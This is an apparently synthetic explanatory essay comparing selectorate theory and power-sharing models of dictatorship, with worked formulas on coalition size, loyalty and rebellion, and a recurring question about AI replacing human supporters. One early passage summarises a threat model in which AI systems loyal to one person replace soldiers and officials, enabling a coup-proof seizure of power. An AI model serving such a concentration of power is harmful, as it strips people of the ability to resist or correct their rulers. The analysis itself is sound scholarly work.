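# Selectorate theory and power-sharing models of authoritarian rule: which better predicts how autocracies change when AI replaces human supporters

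## Why dictators need supporters, and how they lose power

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Political scientists also call it a "dictatorship" or an "authoritarian regime." Most people since the first settled communities have lived under autocracy, and roughly 40 percent of the world's countries are still dictatorships, according to *How Dictatorships Work* by Geddes, Wright and Frantz.

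Dictators need soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, and much of the research on autocracy studies the terms on which these people cooperate and how they stop. Three bodies of theory compete to explain this. Selectorate theory starts from the number of supporters a ruler needs, power-sharing models from the balance of power between the ruler and the ruler's allies, and the regime-type approach from whether a party, an army or one person is in charge. Scholars developed all three with human supporters in mind, and the theories give different reasons to expect the ruler's position to change if artificial intelligence takes over much of those supporters' work.

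### The work that supporters do

The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects against their will, but needed his palace guards to follow him willingly. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of economists' work on dictatorship, start from the same premise and add that every way of securing support has drawbacks.

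The most obvious service that supporters provide to a dictator is force. In December 1989 the Romanian government called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. As Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Ceaușescu promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the streets. When protest spread across the country, the army stopped obeying, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Rulers who understand this danger pay their officers first. Robert Mugabe kept paying his senior officers while Zimbabwe went through drought, famine and cholera, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith observed in presenting *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011).

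A ruler also relies on informers and advisers to learn which general is unhappy, which ministers have been meeting, and whether the harvest reports are true. But a competent subordinate is also more dangerous as a traitor, so the ruler has to weigh competence against loyalty. Egorov and Sonin find that dictators usually end up badly informed and surrounded by loyal people who are not very competent.

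Dictators also need officials to handle tax files, permits and court papers, and these officials apply the rules with some judgement of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could weaken people's hold on their institutions, argues that this human element keeps even autocratic states at least loosely tied to human needs.

A ruler also needs people to produce wealth he can tax. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith advise their imaginary dictator to tax heavily, but not so heavily that people stop working. They allow one exception, for a ruler with plenty of foreign aid, which is an existing example of income that does not depend on the ruler's own subjects.

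Replacing a supporter with AI means having a machine do one of these jobs, such as a drone patrolling the square or a language model reading officials' messages for signs of disloyalty. This matters politically because a person can refuse the job, ask more for it, or do it for somebody else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes the extreme case, in which AI systems loyal to one person do the military, administrative and economic work. Strikes and disobedience then lose their force, and the ruler can discard even the people who helped seize power.

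AI may well replace supporters unevenly. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats enormous powers of surveillance, while enforcement still falls to henchmen, who can shirk, defect or disobey. AI can also create supporters. José Kaire (2026) takes China as the main case in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*. The state has promoted AI firms that share Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs, and Xi has placed a close ally at the head of the commission that oversees the sector. Kaire reasons that if the new technology elite owes its success to the leader, it could become an alternative base of support and give the leader more room to act against the established elite. Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far this goes.

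### How dictators fall

The usual image of a falling dictator is a crowd in the capital's main square. Most dictators go differently. Svolik collected data on leadership changes in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008, and Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, summarise them. About two thirds of the changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about one third involved open violence. (A single change can fall under all three headings.)

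Svolik also counted who did the removing. Of the 316 leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means, the manner of exit was clear for 303:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

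Insiders removed more than six times as many dictators as uprisings did. Svolik labels all 205 cases coups, using the word more broadly than usual to cover removal by anyone inside the regime. He counts both the officers' overthrow of Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 and the replacement of Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev by party colleagues in 1964. The table also leaves out leaders who died naturally or who left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Including them lowers the insiders' share from 68 percent to roughly 45 percent.

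These proportions have also changed over time. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012. Their figures, in the article *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* from the Australian broadcaster SBS, show that revolts accounted for 4 percent of autocrats' exits during the Cold War and 12 percent after it. In 2010–2012, the years around the Arab Spring, the share was a quarter, though three years is a small sample. Coups became much rarer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that this may be partly because Western powers' aims changed after the Cold War. They also note that military regimes, which made up 38 percent of all autocracies between 1940 and 1990, had fallen to less than 10 percent.

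Counts of how dictators fell also miss threats that changed a ruler's behaviour without being carried out. Egorov and Sonin make this point about revolutions. A ruler who fears the crowd buys it off or jails its organisers, so the uprising never enters the data. The categories also overlap. Ceaușescu, for example, fell to a crowd only after the army had stopped obeying him. The figures therefore show that the people best placed to remove a dictator are usually those close to him, but not that the population is unimportant.

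Svolik concludes that dictators face two separate conflicts. The problem of control is the conflict between the rulers and the population they exclude from power. The problem of power-sharing is the conflict between the dictator and the allies he needs to govern. Both are worse than their democratic counterparts because no independent authority can enforce an agreement and any party to a dispute may resort to violence. Soldiers are part of both problems because an army strong enough to hold down the population can also overthrow the ruler. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore changes the threat the ruler faces from the population and from the army, though not necessarily by the same amount.

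### Three starting points

Selectorate theory takes the size of a ruler's coalition as given. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and their colleagues ask how many people a ruler must keep content to stay in power, and how large a pool the ruler can draw them from. Smith estimates that a US president needs about 35 million voters, while people who studied North Korea under Kim Jong-il argued over whether he needed seven supporters or eight. Rulers do best with a small coalition from a large pool, because each supporter then knows how easily they could be replaced. Nearly everything else in the theory, from tax rates to foreign aid, follows from those two numbers, so Gehlbach and colleagues class it as a study of the effects of institutions, in contrast to work on why anyone complies with them.

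Power-sharing models take the balance of power between a ruler and the ruler's allies as given. In Svolik's account, most dictators begin unable to govern without partners. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, for example, he relied on a coalition of his father's old comrades, businessmen and Baath Party officials. The ruler would like to take more than the agreed share, and no court can enforce the bargain, which is known as the commitment problem. The allies' only real protection is their ability to replace the ruler. On this view, the number of allies matters less than whether they could still win a fight against the ruler.

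The regime-type approach, whose leading proponents include Geddes, Wright and Frantz, takes as given who controls decisions and appointments, whether a ruling party, the officer corps, or one person and their circle. It is more a classification than a model. Its users look for patterns in how each type of regime behaves and ends, and expect the next case of that type to follow them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz reason this way when they link the decline of coups to the disappearance of military regimes.

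### What a model of a dictatorship contains

Selectorate theory and the power-sharing models both use game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's best choice depends on what the others do. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, their possible actions, what they know, the outcome of each combination of actions, and how much each player values each outcome. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one per player, where no player could do better by changing only their own plan. An equilibrium can be unfair or inefficient.

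A small example shows the reasoning in a model by Daron Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, which Gehlbach and colleagues describe. Three members of a ruling group hold power of 3, 4 and 5. Any subgroup with more combined power than the rest can eliminate the rest, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. The members with 3 and 4 could together eliminate the member with 5, but the member with 3 will refuse because the member with 4 would then eliminate the weaker partner. The weaker member of every other pair will refuse for the same reason, so all three survive.

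If a fourth member with power of 10 joins, none of the original three dares to side with this member against the others, since 10 beats any two of them. But the three together have 12 and know that they can live with one another afterwards, so they eliminate the fourth. Acemoglu and co-authors liken this to the fate of Lavrentii Beria, whom the other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death. If the fourth member's power rises from 10 to 13, say through weapons that need no human crew, it exceeds the others' combined 12, and the fourth member can eliminate them all.

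Many models also run over time and need a measure of how much a player values the future. This is the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payment of 1 next year is worth δ today, the same payment in two years is worth δ², and a payment of 1 every year for ever, starting now, is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Suppose a general earns 1 unit a year by staying loyal, or can take 4 units now by joining a plot and get nothing afterwards. If he values each year's income at δ times the previous year's, staying loyal is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least 4 when δ is at least 0.75. A general who expects a purge soon will put less weight on later salaries, as if δ had fallen, so the same salary may no longer be enough to keep him loyal.

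When the same players interact repeatedly and care enough about the future, the model alone cannot predict which arrangement will emerge, because many can be equilibria, some generous and some brutal. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, also warn against taking the small number of players literally. A game between a dictator and one subordinate simplifies a real dictatorship about as much as a game between one principal and one agent simplifies a large firm.

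### What would count as predicting better

One framework predicts better than another if it lets an observer say before a change happens what direction it will take, when it will come and who will lose. The prediction must come beforehand because, after a purge, an observer can easily say that the coalition had shrunk, the balance of power had shifted or the regime had become personalist, and all three descriptions will fit.

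*Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) first estimates the risks of revolution and of a coup, using the leader's health among other things. It then tests whether leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and concentrate power when insiders are. This approach predicts the direction of change from the estimated risks, whether or not a revolt or coup takes place. It also extends selectorate theory by no longer treating the coalition as fixed.

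Cuba's party and army have gained strength relative to the leader since the late 2010s. Kaire therefore expects further economic opening to bring more repression, because a leader who needs strong insiders reassures them by cracking down on outsiders. Kaire does not say when this will happen. Kaire is more hesitant about Venezuela, where a US raid removed Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and it is too early to know whether the remaining insiders will gain independence from the new leadership.

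With AI, timing may be the hardest of the three to predict. Suppose a ruler orders machines to replace the palace guard. An observer who predicts only that the guards will lose their influence is right about the direction and the losers. But the observer may still be wrong about what happens to the ruler, because the guards can overthrow the ruler any time before the machines arrive.

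## Selectorate theory: coalition size and the price of loyalty

Whether palace guards stay loyal until their replacements arrive depends partly on what the ruler pays them and what a rival could offer. Selectorate theory explains how much a ruler must pay to keep such supporters loyal. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out the core model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and developed it at length in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

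The selectorate is everyone with some institutional say in choosing the ruler, and S is its size. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, and W is its size. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. In a junta, the selectorate might be the officer corps and the winning coalition a group of generals and colonels.

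A ruler can reward these people with private goods, such as a monopoly licence or the freedom to take bribes, which go only to coalition members. Or the ruler can supply public goods, such as national defence, reliable courts or a free press, which benefit everyone in the country.

### The contest between ruler and challenger

Each round of the model has four steps.

1. The ruler, who has revenue R, names a coalition and offers its members a mix of public and private goods. Whatever the ruler does not spend, the ruler keeps.
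2. A challenger names a rival coalition, including at least one of the ruler's own supporters, and makes an offer out of the same revenue.
3. The members of the selectorate choose between the two. The challenger wins only if the ruler keeps fewer than W supporters and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose the challenger.
4. The winner delivers what they offered, and a new round begins with a new challenger.

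The game repeats without end, and everyone discounts later rounds by the factor δ.

So far the ruler and the challenger are evenly matched. But members of the selectorate differ slightly in how attached they are to any particular leader, whether through friendship, shared ideology or something else. This gives the ruler an advantage, because everyone knows who the ruler's natural supporters are and the ruler has already filled the coalition with them. The challenger's natural supporters become known only after the challenger takes office.

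Suppose a colonel in the ruler's coalition is thinking of defecting. The challenger can credibly offer the colonel a share of the whole treasury on the day of the takeover, because the challenger needs the colonel that day. A promise about the following year is worth much less, because by then the challenger will know which members of the selectorate are most attached to the new leadership, and so cheapest to keep, and will build a lasting coalition from them. If all S members of the selectorate are equally likely to fill the W places in that coalition, the colonel's chance of being included is W/S.

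The ruler can offer the colonel a steady income without that doubt, and can therefore keep the colonel's support while paying less than the challenger offers today. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the resulting reluctance to defect the loyalty norm, though it has nothing to do with devotion. If W is 5 and S is 10, a defector has an even chance of a lasting place under the new ruler. If S is 1,000 with W unchanged, the chance is one in 200, and a sensible colonel stays with the current ruler.

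In equilibrium the ruler always matches the challenger's best offer, so no ruler in the basic model loses power. The authors treat the ruler's leftover money as a rough measure of safety, reasoning that a ruler can spend it in a crisis. They also consider only strategies that depend on the current situation, not on past behavior. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it rules out arrangements in which supporters jointly punish a ruler for breaking an earlier promise, which power-sharing theorists consider central.

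W must also be no more than about half of S. Above that, a ruler does better by stopping the challenger from assembling W people than by keeping W supporters, and several of the results reverse. The authors think such systems are rare.

### Why small coalitions get private goods

A ruler with $1,000 could divide it among his coalition or spend it all on a public good worth $20 to every citizen. Members of a coalition of 10 would prefer the cash, because each would get $100. In a coalition of 100, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public good. Members of a coalition of 50 would be indifferent, because each would get $20 in value either way.

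Coalition size therefore acts as the price of private goods. In a coalition of W members, giving each member one more unit costs the ruler W units, while a public good costs the same whatever the coalition's size. In the full model, rulers supply both, and the mix shifts towards public goods as W grows.

*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, shows how wasteful a small coalition can be. Suppose a public good costs p and is worth 1 to each citizen. The country gains from it whenever p is smaller than the population, but the ruler's supporters want it only when p is smaller than W, the size of the coalition. In a country of ten million people with a coalition of 1,000, a ruler who has only those supporters to please will turn down a project that costs 5,000 and is worth ten million. A challenger has more reason to offer the project, because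 the challenger cannot yet promise anyone a place in the coalition. Under the slides' assumptions, the challenger proposes it whenever p is smaller than S, the size of the selectorate.

Most real policies mix public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates on African governments whose marketing boards bought farmers' crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price. To keep production going, the governments provided cheap loans, subsidised seed and fertiliser, and access to irrigation. A better crop price would have helped every farmer, whereas subsidies let officials choose which farmers to help.

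The kind of reward also affects loyalty. A supporter dropped from the coalition can still use the courts and roads but loses the monopoly licence. A defector in a country with a small coalition and a large selectorate is therefore more likely to be left out of the next coalition, and loses more if that happens.

### A worked example

This example is simpler than the published models. It leaves out public goods to make the arithmetic easier to follow, so the ruler can offer only private goods. It also assumes that supporters value every unit of money equally and that a challenger can offer the entire budget once.

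Let g be what the ruler pays each coalition member per year. A loyal member receives g every year, which is worth g/(1 − δ) in total. A defector receives an equal share of the whole budget at once, R/W, and from the next year has a W/S chance of drawing the ordinary salary g from the new ruler. The ruler pays just enough to make the two equal:

g/(1 − δ) = R/W + (W/S) × δg/(1 − δ).

Solving for g gives

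g = (R/W) × (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S).

The formula for private goods that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) derive in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* reduces to this one under the same assumptions. With R = 1,000, S = 1,000 and δ = 0.9, the results are:

| Coalition size (W) | Pay per member | Total pay | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.36 | 182 | 818 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 105 | 895 |
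| 5 | 20 | 100 | 900 |

If the challenger could guarantee defectors a permanent place in the coalition, the ruler would have to pay out all 1,000, whatever the coalition's size. Because the challenger cannot guarantee this, the ruler keeps 818 even when W is 500, so the ruler has most of this advantage before the coalition becomes small.

In this example, a ruler who dismisses nine tenths of a coalition of 50 saves only about 4 units out of 1,000. Nearly all of the dismissed members' pay goes to the five who remain, each of whom receives almost ten times as much as before. The ruler has to pay them more because a challenger with a smaller coalition would also divide the treasury among fewer people. Each of five conspirators could expect 200, and it takes about 20 a year to make an immediate 200 unattractive. However small the coalition becomes, the total bill stays above R(1 − δ), which is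 100 here.

The size of the selectorate also affects pay. If W stays at 50 and S falls from 1,000 to 100, pay rises from 2.1 to 3.6, because a defector now has an even chance of a lasting place. Patience has a larger effect. If S returns to 1,000 but δ falls to 0.5, meaning that supporters care much less about later years, a coalition of 50 costs the ruler 513 a year. Patient supporters accept less pay because they put a high value on a lasting place, which the challenger cannot promise.

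The finding that a smaller coalition saves the ruler so little depends heavily on the windfall. The model in *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* has only one round, and a defector cannot count on a share even on the day of the takeover. The defector has a W/S chance of receiving R/W, for an expected payoff of R/S, and the ruler only has to match that. With the numbers above, each member earns 1 whatever the size of the coalition, so the total bill falls from 500 to 50 to 5 as the coalition shrinks. In this model the ruler keeps the savings, and the survivors of a purge are no better off.

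The choice between the two versions depends on whether plotters can collect their reward during the coup itself. Bueno de Mesquita thinks they can. In Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), a Harvard seminar, he said the challenger offers a very large reward immediately, in effect permission to rob the palace. That seems right for officers whose troops are in the palace, but less obviously right for a tax official or an informer, who has to wait for the new ruler to pay.

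### Who wants a larger coalition, and who wants a smaller one

The model also implies that rulers want a small W and a large S. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark that a ruler's ideal system is an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, in which almost anyone could in principle join the coalition but few do. People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they want a large W and a small S.

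Like the outsiders, coalition members prefer a small S, because a larger pool makes them easier to replace. Their preference about W depends on its current size. In a small coalition, each newcomer reduces the other members' share of the private goods. As the coalition grows, the loyalty norm weakens and the ruler has to spend more to keep everyone, and beyond a certain size this extra spending outweighs the loss from sharing. Members' welfare therefore falls steeply and then rises slowly as the coalition grows, a curve that Bueno de Mesquita compared to the Nike logo in the Growth Lab seminar. In the 2008 paper's numerical example, which has a population of 10,000, members are worst off in a coalition of 377.

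In a monarchy, the king and a small court agree that the court should stay small. If the court grows past the size at which courtiers are worst off, they begin to gain from further growth while the king continues to lose, and the two come into conflict over the constitution. Coalition members have the most reason to want change near this size, because either a larger or a smaller coalition could make them better off. *Coups* (2025), a recent extension of the theory, therefore lists a coalition of about this size among the conditions that make a coup likely.

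A member gains from a smaller coalition only by remaining in it. Suppose the ruler in the worked example announces that 5 of the 50 members will stay, without naming them. Those who stay will earn 20 instead of 2.1, but each member has only a one-in-ten chance of staying, so expected pay is 2.0, slightly less than the present salary. Expected pay has to fall because the ruler's total wage bill falls. If the other 45 also face prison or execution, the gamble is far worse. And if members know how they rank in the ruler's favour, the lowest-ranked member will defect at the first sign of a cut.

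Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude in the 2008 paper that a ruler has to present a purge as an accomplished fact. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who took over the Iraqi presidency on 16 July 1979. Six days later he summoned Iraq's leading officials to the ruling Baath party's headquarters, announced that he had uncovered a plot, and had its 68 supposed members named one at a time. Armed guards escorted out those who would not leave, and 22 of the accused were later executed. The remaining officials cheered once they understood they had survived. Saddam had the meeting filmed and circulated the recording.

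Bueno de Mesquita argued in the Growth Lab seminar that supporters who keep receiving more than the ruler needs to pay them should suspect that a purge is coming, and may plot a coup to avoid it.

### Replaceable by whom?

In the original model, a new ruler learns everyone's loyalties immediately and reshuffles the coalition once. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita 2023) makes the learning gradual. In each period, the ruler detects each unreliable member with probability q and replaces those detected. If half of the first coalition is unreliable and q is 0.2, a member's risk of losing their place is 10 percent in the first period and about 2 percent in the eleventh, if they have lasted that long. Members who have can expect many more years of income, so the ruler can pay them less each year and still be safer than before.

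Under the loyalty norm, supporters are loyal because a challenger could easily do without them. This refinement shows that they have less reason to be loyal if the present ruler could also easily do without them and might drop them. In the worked example with a coalition of 50, if whoever is in power drops each member with a probability of 10 percent a year, and dropped members get nothing afterward, the salary needed to keep members loyal nearly doubles, from 2.1 to 4.0.

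Rulers therefore benefit when supporters expect to be secure under the present ruler and insecure under the next one, not simply when supporters are replaceable. Anything that makes supporters feel dispensable to both rulers can lower the price of their loyalty in one way and raise it in another, and the original model includes only the effect that lowers it.

### Revolution and the freedom to organise

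The 2008 paper adds a revolutionary, who promises the population a system with a coalition of half the country. Citizens rebel if the chance of success multiplied by the gain from success exceeds what they expect to lose by taking part. Public goods make life under the present ruler more bearable, which reduces the gain from a revolution. But some of them, such as freedom of assembly, a free press and open government, also help people organise, which raises its chance of success.

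In the paper's numerical example the cost of rebelling is 7, and its formulas imply the following:

| Public goods supplied | Chance of success | Gain from success | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 35% | 20 | 7 |
| 330 | 73% | 14 | 10 |
| 465 | 96% | 7.3 | 7 |

Citizens revolt when public goods are between 233 and 465. At 233 they are unhappy but would probably lose a revolt, and at 465 they would almost certainly win but no longer have much to gain. A ruler who ignored the danger of revolt would provide public goods within this range at any coalition size between 39 and 662.

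A ruler in this position can cut public goods to 233 or raise them to 465. Cutting them shrinks the economy, and therefore tax revenue, but makes coalition members more loyal because they depend more on private goods. Raising them does the reverse. In the example, the ruler does better by suppressing freedoms when the coalition is 494 or smaller and by supplying them when it is larger.

A ruler who relies on taxes loses revenue by suppressing the freedoms that make people productive, but oil revenue and foreign aid arrive regardless. Such income therefore makes suppression a more attractive response to the threat of revolution. It also increases that threat, because under a small coalition the public sees very little of the money and so has more to gain from a revolution.

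Suppression can also make a purge easier. It leaves coalition members worse off, so they have more to gain from a smaller coalition if they remain in it. People outside the coalition have no reason to object, because within that range they receive the same low level of public goods whatever the coalition's size.

### Coups, illness and the direction of change

In *Political Succession*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017) add coups, failing health and economic shocks, and find that a greater risk of losing power in one way increases the risk of losing it in others. Their 2022 paper on unrealised threats explains that this happens because loyalty depends on future payments. Supporters of a dying ruler start looking for their next source of income. Citizens who learn of the illness have reason to hope the security forces will stand aside, so they are more willing to march. Insiders may then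 remove the ruler before protesters do. In 2019, insiders in Algeria and Sudan ousted Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Omar al-Bashir after weeks of mass protest.

Economic decline is less dangerous to a ruler's standing with insiders, as long as he can still pay them. Robert Mugabe's coalition was well paid through Zimbabwe's crises, but turned on him when his health was failing and its members feared that his wife would succeed him.

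Rulers who concentrate power to guard against a coup purge disloyal members of the winning coalition (W), which makes it smaller. Those who liberalise to avert a revolution placate the public with public goods and enlarge the coalition to match. Bueno de Mesquita's favourite example of a liberalising ruler is Jerry Rawlings of Ghana. A dying ruler has another reason to enlarge the coalition, since the successor will bear most of the burden.

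These predictions partly conflict. In the 2008 model, a ruler with a small coalition and plenty of oil responds to a threat of revolution by suppressing freedoms, and would like to shrink the coalition as well. The 2022 paper's general hypothesis predicts a larger coalition instead. For such a regime, the 2008 model seems the better guide because it takes the source of revenue into account. When the risks of a coup and a revolution are both high, the ruler has to gamble on which is worse. The theory then predicts large institutional changes but not their direction.

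### Where W and S come from

When José Morales-Arilla, who moderated the Growth Lab seminar, said that the theory explains too little about how coalitions change size, its authors replied that they had studied "a very static theory" for twenty-five years. Even in the later work, the starting values of W and S come from a country's institutions, such as its party rules, chain of command and method of succession, and no equation in the theory connects either number to technology.

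This is a serious gap for predicting what happens as machines take over supporters' work. The basic model gives every member of the selectorate equal weight, so a tank commander and a party delegate each count as one. If drones replace a thousand conscripts who never had any say in who rules, W stays the same. If they replace ten commanders whose refusal could have brought the ruler down, W may fall by ten, or by less if the engineers who maintain the drones gain that power.

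S may change at the same time as W. Suppose W falls from 50 to 5 in the worked example, but only ten people in the country are qualified to fill the five positions. A defector again has an even chance of a lasting place, so each of the five can demand 36 a year instead of 20, and the ruler's total bill rises from 105 to 182. If the pool of candidates stays at 1,000, the same fall in W reduces the bill to 100. The theory gives a definite prediction in each case, but an observer needs other evidence to know which case has occurred.

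## Power-sharing: promises kept only under threat of rebellion

Selectorate theory explains how much a ruler must give supporters to win their loyalty, while power-sharing theorists ask what those supporters can do if the ruler wins their loyalty and then stops rewarding them.

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, use "power sharing" only for deals in which rulers share the spoils of office and also give up enough power that they would suffer for breaking the deal. They call a deal that only shares spoils a spoils transfer. In Saudi Arabia and other oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula, for example, citizens receive well-paid public jobs and in return do not organise politically. The jobs give them no means of punishing a government that takes the jobs away. In England after 1688, by contrast, Parliament approved budgets for one year at a time and controlled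 the army's funding, so a king who broke his agreements risked running out of money.

By this test, Meng and colleagues classify the selectorate model as one of pure spoils transfers. The ruler's payments in one round do not restrict the ruler's choices in the next, and coalition members gain no power to keep their places.

### Is the threat of defection enough?

Selectorate theorists could reply that supporters in their model can enforce the ruler's promises. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a new challenger appears in every round, and a ruler who offers too little loses both the coalition and the office. Supporters need no council or written agreement, because they can defect to the challenger.

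This explains why the ruler keeps paying supporters, but not why the ruler would keep any particular promise. The ruler only has to match what a challenger can credibly offer at the time. In the earlier worked example, a ruler who promised 50 supporters 3.6 a year and then enlarged the selectorate from 100 to 1,000 members could cut their pay to 2.1 without losing any of them. In the model, a new challenger also appears automatically every round, whereas real dictators work hard to prevent that.

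Magaloni (2008) goes further in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, arguing that immediate payments cannot hold a ruling coalition together. In her game, a potential rival decides whether to build a subversive organisation, the dictator decides whether to pay the rival, and the rival decides whether to rebel. The dictator has no reason to pay a rival who has no organisation and so poses no threat, while a rival who has built one may take the money and rebel anyway.

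Suppose that the dictator's office is worth 100, that the rival's organisation controls a tenth of this, and that a rebellion costs 20 and succeeds half the time. Rebelling is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to the rival, and holding back is worth 10. A payment of 15 raises both figures equally, to 45 and 25, so the rival still rebels. Loyal people get nothing in this game, so they have a reason to become a threat to the dictator.

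Magaloni's objection works well against a bribe that the dictator pays in advance. It is weaker against the selectorate model, in which supporters choose a leader first, collect their pay afterwards, and risk losing later salaries if they defect. But this order of events depends on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' assumption that the winner always delivers what he has just offered. Power-sharing models drop that assumption. In them, the ruler first pays or fails to pay, and the supporters then decide whether to rebel.

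### How many allies a rebellion needs

Boix and Svolik's *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* presents a power-sharing model in which the main quantities are shares of power, not numbers of people. The formulas here come from the working paper that preceded the 2013 journal article. Boix and Svolik use "rebellion" broadly, to include coups and plots.

Let the total power in the country be 1. The ruler holds a share λ, and the rest belongs to notables, who have influence locally but are each too weak to matter nationally. Governing takes a share κ, which is more than half. A ruler with less than this recruits just enough allies from among the notables to make up the difference, so the allies' combined power is

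μ = κ − λ.

A challenger can start with the notables whom the ruler left out. They hold whatever remains after the ruler and the allies have their κ, which is 1 − κ. To reach κ, the challenger must also win over allies who hold κ − (1 − κ) = 2κ − 1. As a fraction of all the ruler's allies, this is

ρ* = (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ).

If governing takes 0.6 of all power, the results are:

| Ruler's own power (λ) | Allies' power (μ) | Power the challenger must win from the allies | Fraction of allies who must rebel (ρ*) |
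|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

The challenger needs 0.2 from the allies in every case. As the ruler grows stronger, the allies together have less power, so a larger fraction of them must defect. At λ = 0.4, a single loyal ally is enough to defeat the rebellion. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the ruler still needs partners, but nobody can form a government without the ruler, and above 0.6 the ruler no longer needs partners. The model covers only rulers below 0.4, whom a united group of allies could still replace.

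Selectorate theory and the Boix–Svolik model both imply that a ruler is safer with a small group of supporters, but for different reasons. In selectorate theory, the loyalty norm protects the ruler. In the Boix–Svolik model, a ruler has few allies because he is strong, and the same strength makes him hard to overthrow. A weak ruler who dismissed half his allies would gain nothing, because he would no longer have enough power to govern.

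Lowering the threshold κ has a less obvious effect, because it reduces the support that both the ruler and a challenger need. If κ falls from 0.6 to 0.55 while the ruler's power stays at 0.3, the fraction of allies who must rebel falls from 0.67 to 0.4. Machines that obey only the ruler would raise λ and make him safer, but machines that would work equally well for anyone who seized power would lower κ and make him easier to replace, unless κ fell far enough for him to govern alone.

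### Why an ally joins or stays out

An ally who stays loyal receives a payment b if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. An ally who rebels receives what the challenger has offered, minus a punishment r if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds if more than a fraction ρ* of the allies take part.

If every ally knew exactly what the challenger was offering, the model could not predict the outcome. Over a wide range of offers, each ally would want to rebel if enough others did and to stay loyal if they did not, so a general rebellion and no rebellion would both be equilibria. Boix and Svolik remove this ambiguity by taking the secrecy of plots seriously. Each ally hears a slightly different version of the offer through private channels and does not know what the others have heard. An ally then joins only if the offer appears to be worth more than

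ρ* × (b + r).

An ally who hears an offer exactly at this cutoff cannot tell whether the others have heard better or worse, so he treats every level of participation, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. The chance that too few will join is therefore ρ*. Loyalty is worth ρ* × b, because the ruler pays only if he survives, and rebellion is worth the offer minus ρ* × r. The two are equal when the offer is ρ* × (b + r), which is the cutoff.

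Suppose that loyal allies earn 1 and that the penalty for joining a failed rebellion is 2. With the three values of ρ* in the table, a challenger has to offer more than 1.2, 2 or 3 to win an ally over. The minimum offer therefore more than doubles as the ruler grows stronger, even though the ruler has raised neither salaries nor penalties.

The formula uses only the sum of pay and punishment, so a ruler can reduce one and increase the other by the same amount without changing the result. Boix and Svolik expect the mix to depend on which is cheaper, and suggest that this may differ between military and civilian regimes.

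The formula has no counterpart to W/S, the defector's chance of a lasting place under a new ruler. Supporters in selectorate theory hold back from a coup because it might succeed and leave them out, while the allies in Boix and Svolik's model hold back because it might fail. A real officer probably has both fears. Training a thousand new candidates for the officer's job would strengthen the first, and giving the ruler a new guard force would strengthen the second.

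### Secrecy and needless rebellions

Boix and Svolik then extend the model from a single rebellion to a relationship that continues from one period to the next. In good times the ruler and the allies have benefits worth 1 to divide, and in a crisis they have nothing. Only the ruler knows which it is, so a ruler who wants to keep everything can tell the allies that the treasury is empty.

The allies cannot tell a lie from a real crisis, so their only protection is to consider a challenger's offer whenever they go unpaid, even if the ruler is honest. If 80 percent of years are good and a rebellion has an even chance of success, an honest ruler has a 10 percent chance (0.2 × 0.5) of losing office each year. Both sides would like to avoid these needless rebellions.

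A council, party committee or legislature can help if its members regularly review revenue and spending. Boix and Svolik assume for simplicity that such a body fully reveals the size of the benefits. The allies then have no reason to rebel in a real crisis, and they can see when the ruler bypasses the council. They still threaten to rebel, but only if the ruler cheats.

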